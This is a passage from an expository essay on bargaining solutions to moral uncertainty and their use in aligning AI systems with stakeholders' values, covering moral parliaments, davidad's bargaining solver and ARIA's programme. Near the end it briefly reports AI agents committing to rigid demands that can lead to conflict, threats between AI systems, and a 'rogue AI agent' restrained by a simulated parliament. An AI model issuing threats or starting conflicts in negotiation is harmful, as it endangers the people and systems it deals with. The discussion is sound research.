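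It's questionable even as an assessment. Human Welfare and Vertebrate Welfare, which together hold 70 seats, both rank clams above lentils, and the No Pork delegates accept either. Only the other ten delegates object to clams, and if dinner is the only motion, they have little to offer in return for votes. The Human Welfare delegates would also refuse any deal that made lentils certain, because they rank lentils last and could keep a 40% chance of pork by voting for it. Lentils look more likely if other motions are open too. Kira's enjoyment of one meal matters little, so the Animal Welfare delegates might win the votes they need with a modest concession on another motion.

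### Does the parliament find compromises that MEC misses?

Newberry and Ord object to MEC because it seldom selects compromises. Suppose option A is worth 1 on T₁ and 0 on T₂, and option B is the reverse. MEC maximises a weighted sum, so a compromise worth 0.55 on both theories wins only if T₁ has between 45% and 55% of the total weight. A compromise worth 0.45 on both never wins, whatever the credences and the exchange rate between the theories. Newberry and Ord find it intuitive that a person should avoid options that are barely conscionable on one of her theories, and they think a parliament can reach a compromise.

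The parliament's voting rule doesn't help the compromise worth 0.45 if the delegates care about expected choiceworthiness. Two of the 100 votes add 0.009 to the expected value on each theory if they go to the compromise, and 0.01 if one goes to A and one to B. Both sides would therefore agree to move their votes from the compromise to A and B. The parliament has an advantage only for compromises that are better than a lottery over A and B.

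### The lottery as disagreement point

Kaczmarek and colleagues point out that Newberry and Ord don't say which formal model of bargaining applies. One possible model, suggested by contributors to the LessWrong forum discussion *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, takes the result of a vote without deals as the disagreement point. In that vote, each delegate chooses her own theory's favourite, so the result is the random dictator point. Some contributors added that the theories should bargain from there on equal terms because the lottery already reflects the credences.

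The three options from the previous section, worth (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1), show how much the disagreement point matters. Suppose T₁ has 80% credence and 80 of 100 delegates, and T₂ has the other 20% and 20 delegates. Without a deal, the lottery gives (0.8, 0.2). Each T₂ delegate who switches her vote to the compromise gains T₁ 0.007 and loses T₂ 0.003. Each T₁ delegate who switches loses T₁ 0.003 and gains T₂ 0.007. So all 20 of T₂'s delegates should switch if enough of T₁'s do too. Both theories do better than under the lottery if 9 to 46 of T₁'s delegates switch, and the Nash solution picks a point in that range.

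| Disagreement point | Exponents | Expected values | Share of votes for the compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery (0.8, 0.2) | Credences | (0.89, 0.25) | 36% |
| Lottery (0.8, 0.2) | Equal | (0.86, 0.33) | 48% |
| (0, 0) | Credences | (0.80, 0.47) | 67% |

With credences as exponents, T₂ gets only about half as much when bargaining starts from the lottery as when it starts from (0, 0). This is because the lottery already gives T₁ most of what it could get, and bargaining covers only the gains beyond that.

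The stipulation about plurality voting increases the difference. In the first two rows, most delegates vote for T₁'s favourite, so it wins and T₂ gets 0, which is less than its expected payoff with no deal. In the third row, the compromise wins and both theories get 0.7. We can't tell from Newberry and Ord's description of the parliament which of these outcomes to expect.

One contributor to the LessWrong discussion reached the opposite conclusion about which theory benefits from starting at the lottery. In the contributor's example, the credences are 90% and 10%, and the efficient outcomes lie on the quarter circle x² + y² = 1. The contributor put the outcome at (0.95, 0.28) for equal bargaining from the lottery and (0.98, 0.16) for credence-weighted bargaining from (0, 0). But the second outcome should be (0.95, 0.32), because the product x⁹y is largest where x² = 0.9. So here too, the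 less credible theory does better when bargaining starts from (0, 0).

### Narrow votes and one big vote

Newberry and Ord raise a serious objection to their own proposal, that the parliament's choices can form a cycle. Suppose someone has equal credence in three theories. The first ranks the options A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two thirds of the delegates then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. When the parliament considers only two options at a time, the delegates have nothing to trade.

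Bundling decisions helps because it gives the delegates something to trade. In an example from the LessWrong discussion, one of two decisions will come up, each with probability 50%. T₁ has two-thirds credence. The first decision matters twice as much as the second under T₁, and half as much under T₂. Without a deal, a lottery selects T₁'s preferred option with probability two-thirds on each decision. Under Nash bargaining with equal bargaining weights and the lottery as the fallback, T₁'s option is always chosen on the first decision and has a one-in-four chance on the second.

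If the parliament votes on each decision separately, it can't make such trades, and the results may be as bad by every theory's standards as those of Jenny's two coin flips. A single vote on everything would avoid this but is as unmanageable as a single bargain over everything. Newberry and Ord recommend convening the parliament for the sort of decision where it seems intuitively appropriate. This is sensible, but it doesn't solve the framing problem. They regard inconsistency across choices as close to necessary for avoiding fanaticism.

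### Giving each theory a share of the budget

In *Wheeling and dealing*, Plant (2022) imagines dividing a person's money and time between sub-agents, each certain of one moral theory, in proportion to her credence in each one's theory. Each sub-agent may spend its share or trade it. Lloyd (2022) develops the idea in detail in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*. Plant and Lloyd later developed a version with Patrick Kaczmarek, which they call Moral Marketplace Theory.

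Kaczmarek and colleagues argue mainly from an example about charitable giving. Jane has 60% credence in a theory that favours deworming programmes and 40% in one that favours local soup kitchens. They think she should split her fortune 60–40, and they expect many people to agree. Under MEC, she would normally give everything to one cause, as in James's case. In the marketplace, each theory's representative spends its share on its favourite cause. No deal would benefit both, so the money stays split 60–40. The marketplace also avoids the weighted coin toss that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt worried about, because replacing the split with a coin toss makes neither side better off.

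Lloyd acknowledges that people also split their money in cases where it looks irrational. Investors whose provider offers four bond funds and one share fund often put four fifths of their savings into bonds, and they do the opposite when the numbers are reversed. Lloyd reports that his intuition about moral uncertainty survives reflection much better, which is some evidence for it, but not much.

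Sometimes the representatives do better by trading. In another case from Kaczmarek and colleagues, Jane is torn equally between total utilitarianism, which favours a fertility charity, and anti-natalism, which holds that creating people is wrong and favours a contraception charity. If each representative funds its favourite, the two donations cancel out. Both theories see some value in malaria nets. With f, c and m as the fractions of her money going to fertility, contraception and malaria, the theories' values are

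10f − 10c + 3m and −10f + 10c + 3m

An even split between fertility and contraception is worth 0 on both theories. If that split is what happens without a deal, the Nash solution is to spend everything on nets, which is worth 3 on both. If Jane instead had 70% credence in utilitarianism and 30% in the other theory, the utilitarian representative would get 4 without a deal, so would refuse to put everything into nets. The Nash solution would then put about 66% of her money into nets and 34% into fertility.

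### Jackson cases

Dividing resources by credence can be disastrous when the theories' projects interfere. Kaczmarek and colleagues illustrate this with a Jackson case, in which a person should take an option she knows isn't the best because trying for the best would be reckless. Ten giraffes are trapped in one mineshaft and twenty canaries in another, and both shafts are about to flood. Using all the available bricks to block one shaft saves the animals in it and drowns the rest. Splitting the bricks between the shafts kills them all. Blocking neither saves six giraffes and twelve canaries. The decision-maker has equal credence in a theory on which all the animals count equally and a theory on which a canary counts a quarter as much as a giraffe.

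Bricks are divisible, but the real choice is between whole plans, so each theory gets a lottery ticket instead of a pile of bricks. The ticket gives its representative a chance, equal to the credence, of deciding what to do. The representatives can make contracts before the draw. Without one, the expected values are 15 and 7.5. Blocking neither shaft is worth 18 and 9, so they agree to do that whoever wins. (The paper's table gives 16 and 8 for this option, which doesn't match the number of animals saved, but the verdict is the same.)

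In Lloyd's version with money, a person has 100 units to spend and equal credence in two theories. If x, y and z are the amounts spent on three goods, the first theory values the outcome at 10x + 9y − 10z and the second at −10x + 9y + 10z. Each theory's representative controls 50 units. If each spends its share on its favourite good, the outcome is worth 0 under both theories. If they contract to buy only the second good, it is worth 900 under both.

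For indivisible choices, then, the marketplace uses the same disagreement point as the parliament with a lottery, and it has the same problem of what to do when there's no deal to make. With 10% credence in a theory that requires pushing a man in front of a trolley to save two others, and 90% in one that forbids it, the tickets imply a 10% chance of pushing him. Kaczmarek and colleagues report that one of them finds this plausible and another finds it "wildly unattractive". They offer a second version of the marketplace theory that uses the parliament's device. The representatives bargain as if the draw will decide, but the person takes the option with the highest probability.

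### Who gets what, and why

Lloyd criticises the asymmetric Nash solution for penalising risk-averse theories. Suppose a person has 60% credence in a theory that favours global health and 40% in one that favours future generations. The first theory values a fraction h of the budget at √h, so it prefers a guaranteed amount to a gamble with the same average. The second values the rest at 1 − h. Global health gets only half the money if bargaining starts from the random dictator point, and about 43% if it starts from each theory's worst outcome. Lloyd sees no reason why a theory's attitude to gambles should cost its favoured charity money, and it's hard to think of one.

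His own theory replaces it with a rule he calls Position Maximin. The rule considers only Pareto efficient outcomes that no theory ranks below disagreement. For each theory, an outcome's score is the fraction of these outcomes that the theory ranks no higher, and the rule chooses the outcome whose lowest score is highest. Unlike the Nash solution, this also works for theories that reject expected utility reasoning. But because the rule counts outcomes, adding slight variants of one option can change the result.

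Kaczmarek and colleagues keep the Nash solution, so a risk-averse theory is guaranteed its initial share but may still do badly when the gains from trade are divided. Unlike Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, they use equal exponents, a difference they call unimportant for their purposes. But equal exponents make the result depend on how finely a person divides her theories. In the malaria case with credences of 70% and 30%, suppose Jane notices that her anti-natalism comes in two versions that agree about all her options. The product now has three factors instead of two, and the share for nets rises from 66% to 73%. Using credences as exponents would prevent this.

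A deeper worry is that these approaches assume proportional shares and don't derive them. Lloyd motivates the shares by analogy with a market, where people trade from their existing property rights. But people can dispute whether a market's starting distribution is fair, and how much say each moral theory should have is much of what a theory of moral uncertainty was supposed to settle. If the appeal of proportional giving is the reason for adopting the shares, it can't also count as an independent success when the approach recommends proportional giving. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt face a similar problem, though, because they choose credences as exponents based on how the resulting model behaves.

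Plant raises a different problem, about the value of studying ethics. If more study would probably lower a person's credence in a theory, that theory's sub-agent stands to lose resources, so it should oppose the study. Lloyd replies that each representative is certain its theory is true, so each expects an honest inquiry to vindicate that theory. In his example with 100 units, both representatives would give up as much as 100 units of value to consult an infallible oracle, since each expects to get 1,000 afterwards instead of 900. MEC also gives a figure of 100.

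### The same inputs under different rules

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, built an online tool for comparing such rules. Users assign delegates to worldviews, choose charitable projects and select a rule for dividing the money. The tool's "Nash bargaining" rule starts from budget shares proportional to credence, so it is closer to Moral Marketplace Theory than to Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's model.

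In the organisation's animal charity example, a donor divides money between projects for farmed chickens, fish, shrimp and insects. Worldviews that give small animals substantial moral weight favour shrimp and insects, while those that base moral weight on features such as the number of neurons favour chickens. With equal numbers of delegates for each worldview, Nash bargaining funds every group except fish. Maximin, which makes the least satisfied worldview as satisfied as possible, gives everything to chickens. A Borda vote, which awards points by rank, selects shrimp. The Borda result differs partly because the vote selects a single recipient.

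A second example models the effective altruism movement, using a 2019 survey of its members' moral views. MEC divides the money between shrimp welfare and AI projects, while the marketplace and Nash bargaining spread it most widely. Rethink Priorities chose some of the default numbers so that the worldviews' rankings would look intuitive, so the allocations aren't worth much as advice. The differences between rules are more informative because all the rules use the same numbers.

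Factual estimates matter too. When Rethink Priorities increased tenfold the estimated scale of a project campaigning for public awareness of existential threats, MEC and Nash bargaining came to favour the project, but approval voting did not. Nash bargaining is unaffected by a worldview's units, but it still responds when one project looks better relative to the others.

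## Should an AI system pursue a bargain among its stakeholders?

People, companies and governments, unlike moral theories, can lie about what they value and threaten to make things worse for one another. This matters if an AI system's policy is supposed to be a fair bargain among them.

David Dalrymple, a software engineer who writes as davidad, included such a bargain in his plan for safe AI, *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022). AI services would help people build a formal model of the world, and other services would help stakeholders express what they want in the model's language. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good results, would then produce candidate policies that give different weights to those wishes.

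A "bargaining solver" would calculate how much utility each candidate policy gives each stakeholder and select a Pareto efficient bargaining solution, using publicly verifiable random numbers for any lottery. Stakeholders would then receive reports on the proposed policy and on what would happen without it. They would decide by weighted majority vote whether to deploy the policy, or use another procedure that a weighted majority prefers.

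The plan doesn't specify which bargaining solution or disagreement point the solver should use. The vote could also undo some of what the solver achieves. If stakeholders with 60% of the votes want a policy that ignores everyone else, they can keep rejecting proposals until they get something closer to it. The bargain then protects the minority only as long as the majority would rather accept it than wait.

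In *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, Kolly and Segerie describe this part of the plan as replacing outer alignment, the problem of giving an AI system the right objective, with a political bargain. They ask who the stakeholders would be, since countries, religions, companies, generations and people not yet born are all candidates. They also ask how these groups would be represented, what weight each would have, and how anyone would measure their gains and losses.

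Who counts as a stakeholder, and with how much weight, can matter more than the choice between the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions. Suppose two blocs with equal weight divide 100 units of a good, and each bloc's utility is proportional to the amount it gets. Both solutions give each bloc 50 units. But if one bloc registers as two stakeholders, each of the three stakeholders gets a third, so that bloc ends up with about 67. Weighting groups by population would prevent this, but it's unclear what the population of a company is, or how many future people to count.

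Representation is difficult even for a single city. For *Negotiative Alignment*, Mushkani, Berard and Koseki (2025) worked with 35 Montreal residents, 12 of whom rated streets on a four-point scale. Some LGBTQIA2+ participants gave one street a 4 for accessibility, while wheelchair users gave it a 1. A representative who reported the average would hide the disagreement that the bargain was meant to settle. The sample is too small to show how common such disagreements are. Mushkani and colleagues propose building formal bargaining into AI tools for urban design so that averaging doesn't hide these disagreements.

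*Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* (2025) partly answers the question about measuring gains. It describes a mediator that knows only which small change each party would like most. Simply adding up these changes doesn't work. If one party wants a number between 0 and 1 to be as low as possible and the other wants it as high as possible, the changes cancel and the number stays where it started, even at 0.9. The paper's algorithm is designed to avoid this, and its result doesn't change if a party's utilities are stretched unevenly, so Ben would no longer get less cake for being risk-averse. But stakeholders would still have to know which change to an AI system's policy they want most, and report it honestly.

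### From the plan to a funding programme

By March 2024, davidad considered that his thesis for Safeguarded AI had largely superseded the original draft. Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), aimed to combine formal world models, mathematical proofs and frontier AI to give quantitative safety guarantees.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), a call for proposals issued that October, kept the bargaining idea. It offered £3.4 million to between two and six teams for up to 18 months. One of its open problems was "quantitative bargaining solutions" for irreconcilable differences in stakeholders' goals, preferences and tolerance of risk. A suggested project, close to the job of the bargaining solver, was to explore the Pareto frontier, the set of all Pareto efficient outcomes, and find a policy that implements a bargaining solution in a reasonable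 number of steps.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists six funded teams. The team whose subject is closest to bargaining, led by the computer scientist Markus Brill, works on aggregating safety preferences. The other five work on law-following AI, formal models of society, governance of AI developers, privacy-preserving verification, and public deliberation about what AI systems should do.

*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026), a paper funded by Brill's project, studies which options a society should consent to at all, a question that comes before any bargain. Each person reports a utility for every option and says which options are acceptable. The output is a set of permitted options, of any size, from which someone else later chooses.

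One of Dong and colleagues' rules protects minorities by letting a group block an option if nobody in the group finds it acceptable and they all rank it low enough, with the threshold depending on the group's size. With ten policies and 100 people, a group of 30 can block a policy that none of them finds acceptable and that they all rank below at least eight others. A second version of the rule makes blocking harder when the option has wide approval. Dong and colleagues tested their rules on five datasets, including political elections and ethical evaluations of AI. Rules that can violate one of the paper's principles in theory also violated it in the data.

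Such a filter could run before a bargaining solver. If the disagreement point stays fixed, removing policies that the solver wouldn't have chosen could change the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution but not the Nash solution.

In May 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme adopted a new thesis focused on tools for formal verification and their use in cybersecurity. ARIA attributed the change to the rapid advance of frontier AI. Dalrymple became a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann took over as programme director. Since the reasons had nothing to do with stakeholder bargaining, the change isn't evidence for or against it.

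### Deep democracy

In *Deep Democracy as a promising target for positive AGI futures*, John (2025) proposes a much broader bargain. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities or better, would be aligned to a process that responds to all of each person's values, however unusual.

The post addresses people who might prefer to align AGI to their own values. They may not have the power to do this, and doing so would be coercive. If many people tried, they would race one another and destroy much of what they care about. Under deep democracy, each person's values get some place in the future, and a 51% majority can't take everything.

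In the comments on the Effective Altruism Forum post, John favours something like Nash bargaining. Everyone rates outcomes from 1 to 10, and the outcome with the highest product of ratings wins. This differs slightly from the Nash solution because it measures gains from zero, a rating no outcome can receive. Suppose two people rate one outcome 10 and 1, and another 3 and 3. The first wins by 10 to 9. On a scale from 0 to 9, the same opinions would be 9 and 0 against 2 and 2, and the second would win.

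A commenter who had implemented Nash bargaining in a moral parliament found the results very sensitive to the default, or disagreement point. Anyone who is happy with the default gets disproportionate power. If the default is no future at all, it's hard to find a bargain that anti-natalists will accept. If the default is that things continue as they are, people who like the present can refuse any big change.

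Another commenter doubted that defaults would matter much, and recommended work on bargaining theory that tries to avoid threats. The first commenter replied with an example in which one worldview cares about suffering everywhere and the other only about what happens nearby. Each pair lists the first worldview's gain first.

| Gains measured from | Option A | Option B | Larger product |
|---|---|---|---|
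| The status quo | (2, 10) | (4, 6) | B (24 against 20) |
| The worst possible outcome | (10,002, 12) | (10,004, 8) | A (about 120,000 against 80,000) |

In both rows, the first worldview gains 2 units from moving from A to B, and the second loses 4. The 2 units raise the first worldview's gain over the worst outcome by only 0.02%. It loses influence because the default is terrible by its standards, and the same can happen to a moral theory.

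John agreed that defaults are a problem and expected that somebody, or some desirable property of the process, would have to be sacrificed. One option is to drop the requirement that everyone do at least as well as under the default. Some people would then have no reason to take part, which would remove much of the appeal of bargaining.

A different objection in the comments is that there may be no single AGI whose values anyone gets to choose. AI companies sell many specialised versions of their models, and these mostly follow users' instructions. Trade also lets people give up what they care about less for what they care about more, without any central process. But trade gives rich people more say, so the commenter suggested that redistributing wealth might achieve some of the aims of deep democracy.

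Dan Hendrycks's *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) discusses a related idea, an automated moral parliament that an AI system would simulate to decide how to act. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) suggests that such a parliament might restrain a rogue AI agent more quickly than a human could.

### Do people prefer the Nash product?

Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, asked US adults to choose the "best compromise" among three health proposals affecting three groups of equal size. In one scenario, the proposals reduced the cost of a medical visit by these amounts:

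| Proposal | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | $51 | $1 | $1 | 53 | 51 |
| Two | $1 | $101 | $101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Three | $51 | $51 | $51 | 153 | 132,651 |

The sum favours the second proposal and the product favours the third. Other scenarios concerned waiting times, travel times or years of life. Some participants also saw a chart showing the sum as an area, a chart showing the product as a volume, or both. Each version of the study collected 216 responses to scenarios in which the two rules favoured different proposals.

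Without charts, 116 responses (54%) matched the product and 37 (17%) matched the sum. With charts, between 67% and 76% matched the product. This share was highest with the area chart, even though any bias from that chart should have favoured the sum. Participants also preferred the product to a sum with a penalty for inequality and to a rule based only on the worst-off group.

The result without charts is weaker than it looks, because many participants apparently struggled with the raw numbers. In control scenarios where the sum and the product favoured the same proposal, participants without charts selected it in only 42% of responses, compared with 33% for random guessing. With charts, they selected it in between 64% and 76% of responses.

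GPT-4 favoured the product even more strongly than people did. But in the control scenarios built from the same three numbers (1, 51 and 101), GPT-4 did better than chance only when the prompt described how to calculate the product. Smaller models were closer to chance. These models are old, so the results are a poor guide to what current ones would choose.

The experiments are some evidence that people would find an AI system's choices more acceptable if it used the Nash product. They don't test the main reason for using the Nash solution, which is that utilities may not be comparable, because a dollar saved by one group is easy to compare with a dollar saved by another. Every proposal also improved on the status quo for everyone, and no group had a better fallback or could threaten another.

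The choice of rule may seldom matter in practice. Moore and colleagues applied both rules to existing datasets of value judgements. In the largest dataset, the two rules gave different results in 1,521 of 98,694 cases, about 1.5%. That rate depends heavily on how researchers turn judgements into numbers.

Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, go further and treat the Nash solution as one way to define the ideal that AI systems should approximate. Calculating it for every decision would take too many resources, so a system should often follow rules and simulate a bargain only when that is worth the effort. Formally, it should choose the method with the highest expected Nash product minus a penalty for the resources the method uses. Subtracting this penalty loses one of the Nash solution's main attractions, which is that it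 doesn't depend on the units used to measure each person's utility. If one person's utilities double, the product doubles but the penalty doesn't, so a mere change of units can make a more resource-intensive method worthwhile.

Levine and colleagues gave language models 240 cases that an AI agent might face, such as whether to open a protected file when its owner can't be reached. In half of them, breaking a common rule would benefit everyone involved. Models prompted to simulate a bargain gave the intended answer almost every time but generated the most text. Models prompted to follow rules did badly on cases where the intended answer was to break the rule. The researchers wrote the intended answers themselves, using the bargaining ideal, so the experiment shows that models can apply the ideal but not that it's the right one.

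A simulation in *Bargaining Over Bias*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, seems to count against Nash bargaining. Its 20 stakeholders negotiated over an AI system's fairness threshold, the weight it should give to harms, and how much accuracy to give up. Over 150 rounds, a method that first narrowed the options using the stakeholders' median positions and then applied Nash bargaining scored 4.06, compared with 2.54 for Nash bargaining alone. The combined method reached agreement in every round, whereas a rule requiring unanimity never did.

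However, the score was the sum of stakeholders' satisfaction, which isn't what the Nash solution maximises. If the simulation found the exact Nash solution and both methods had the same options, the combined method must have left at least one stakeholder worse off than under the Nash solution, which is Pareto efficient. The simulation is more useful as evidence about which procedures reach agreement, but the researchers specified the stakeholders' preferences, and real stakeholders might be more stubborn or less honest.

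### Who benefits from a fallback or a threat?

If the two stakeholders in the earlier example are dividing 100 units of computing power, then under the Nash solution the first stakeholder gets 50 units plus half the difference between its fallback and the second's.

| First party's fallback | Second party's fallback | Nash division |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50 and 50 |
| 40 | 0 | 70 and 30 |
| 0 | −20 | 60 and 40 |
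| −20 | −20 | 50 and 50 |

In the second row, the first party might be a company that will keep 40 units whatever happens. In the third, the first party can threaten to leave the other party with 20 units less than nothing, and it gains 10 units without carrying out the threat. In the last row, it gains nothing because carrying out the threat would hurt it as much as the other party.

In the third row, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the threatening party only about 54.5 if the possible deals are limited to divisions of the 100 units. The solution gives each party the same fraction of its greatest possible gain, and the threat raises the victim's greatest possible gain from 100 to 120, so the victim must gain more than the threatening party. The solution therefore reduces the reward for making threats but doesn't remove it.

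One reply is to exclude threats from the disagreement point. Levine and colleagues measure gains from a baseline without cooperation, and require agreements to be free of deception, manipulation and coercion. The third row would then go back to an even split. The second would probably stay at 70 and 30, which is fair only if the company is entitled to its 40 units. Someone also has to decide whether a trade embargo or a strike is coercion or just a refusal to cooperate. And a party that can carry out its threat may not accept a calculation that ignores the threat.

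In *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026), published by the research group Center on Long-Term Risk, DiGiovanni leaves open whether advanced AI systems will settle on a cooperative solution. In this model, two AI agents can commit themselves before they bargain, for instance by making it impossible to accept less than a certain share. If one commits to demanding 50% and the other 70%, they reach no deal, and each does whatever it planned to do in that case, which may include starting a conflict.

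One commitment that DiGiovanni lists is adopting a surrogate goal, an extra goal that gives others something less harmful to threaten. For example, a system might be trained to care about a worthless token as much as its owner cares about real property. A rival could then threaten the token instead, and carrying out the threat would do little harm. This wouldn't change the 60–40 division, but it would make a failed negotiation much less harmful. Developers could also put strong norms of impartial bargaining in a published specification of how a model should behave, which others could audit.

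### The incentive to misreport

A bargaining solver can only use the preferences it is given. In the cake example, Ben gets a third under the Nash solution because he is risk-averse, but he would get half if he claimed to value every slice equally.

A stakeholder can also gain by understating the value of a compromise. Suppose Ana and Ben have equal weight, disagreement is worth (0, 0) to them, and the options are worth (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1). If both are honest, the Nash solution is the compromise, (0.7, 0.7). If Ana claims the compromise is worth only 0.4 to her, the solution becomes a lottery with a 5/6 chance of the compromise and a 1/6 chance of her favourite. Her true expected utility rises to 0.75, and Ben's falls to 0.58. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, the same lie gives her 0.77 and him 0.54.

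If both of them tell this lie, the compromise looks worse than a coin toss between their favourites, so the solver tosses the coin and each gets 0.5 instead of 0.7.

*Redesigning Disclosure Norms for AI-Mediated Commercial Negotiations* (Pelled and Naftali Ben-Zion, 2026) describes a similar dilemma in business, where parties withhold information to protect their position and end up with inefficient contracts. The paper proposes an AI intermediary that takes private information from both sides and drafts terms without necessarily revealing it. That should make people less afraid of what the other side will learn, but Ana's lie would work just as well on an intermediary, because it would change which terms the intermediary rates best.

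The problem is easier when the parties are moral theories inside an AI system. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) trained simple agents using several theories at once. One of their methods, "Nash voting", is unrelated to the Nash solution. It is named after Nash equilibrium, in which no party can do better by changing only its own strategy. Each theory gets a budget of votes to influence the agent's actions. A theory that only slightly prefers one action may spend its whole budget on it, and a compromise that is no theory's favourite can't win, whereas the Nash solution often selects such compromises.

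To prevent tactical voting, Ecoffet and Lehman also tried calculating each theory's preferences directly and rescaling them to the same variance. This works because the designers have access to each theory's values. Ecoffet and Lehman acknowledge that getting people to report their preferences honestly is harder.

### Which solution is fair?

Even honest parties with no threats to make may disagree about which rule to use. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) considers AI systems that meet after different organisations have trained them separately. In one game, the first player gets 4 and the second gets 1 if both choose B, each gets 2 if both choose S, and neither gets anything if their choices differ.

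B gives the largest sum, and S gives the best result for the worse-off player. The Nash solution is a shared coin toss between them, worth (3, 1.5). The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is the same, because the coin toss gives each player three quarters of its best result. Each choice follows a reasonable principle, but if one developer trains its system to maximise the sum and another trains its system to help the worse-off player, the systems choose differently and both get nothing.

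A single bargaining solver would avoid this failure, but stakeholders would first have to agree on its rule, and those who expect to do better under another rule have a reason to object. For systems trained separately, Stastny and colleagues propose policies that can follow more than one fairness norm, depending on how the other system behaves. These policies significantly increased cooperation in their experiments. However, a system that adapts to other norms is easier to exploit, because a rival can insist on whichever norm gives it the most.
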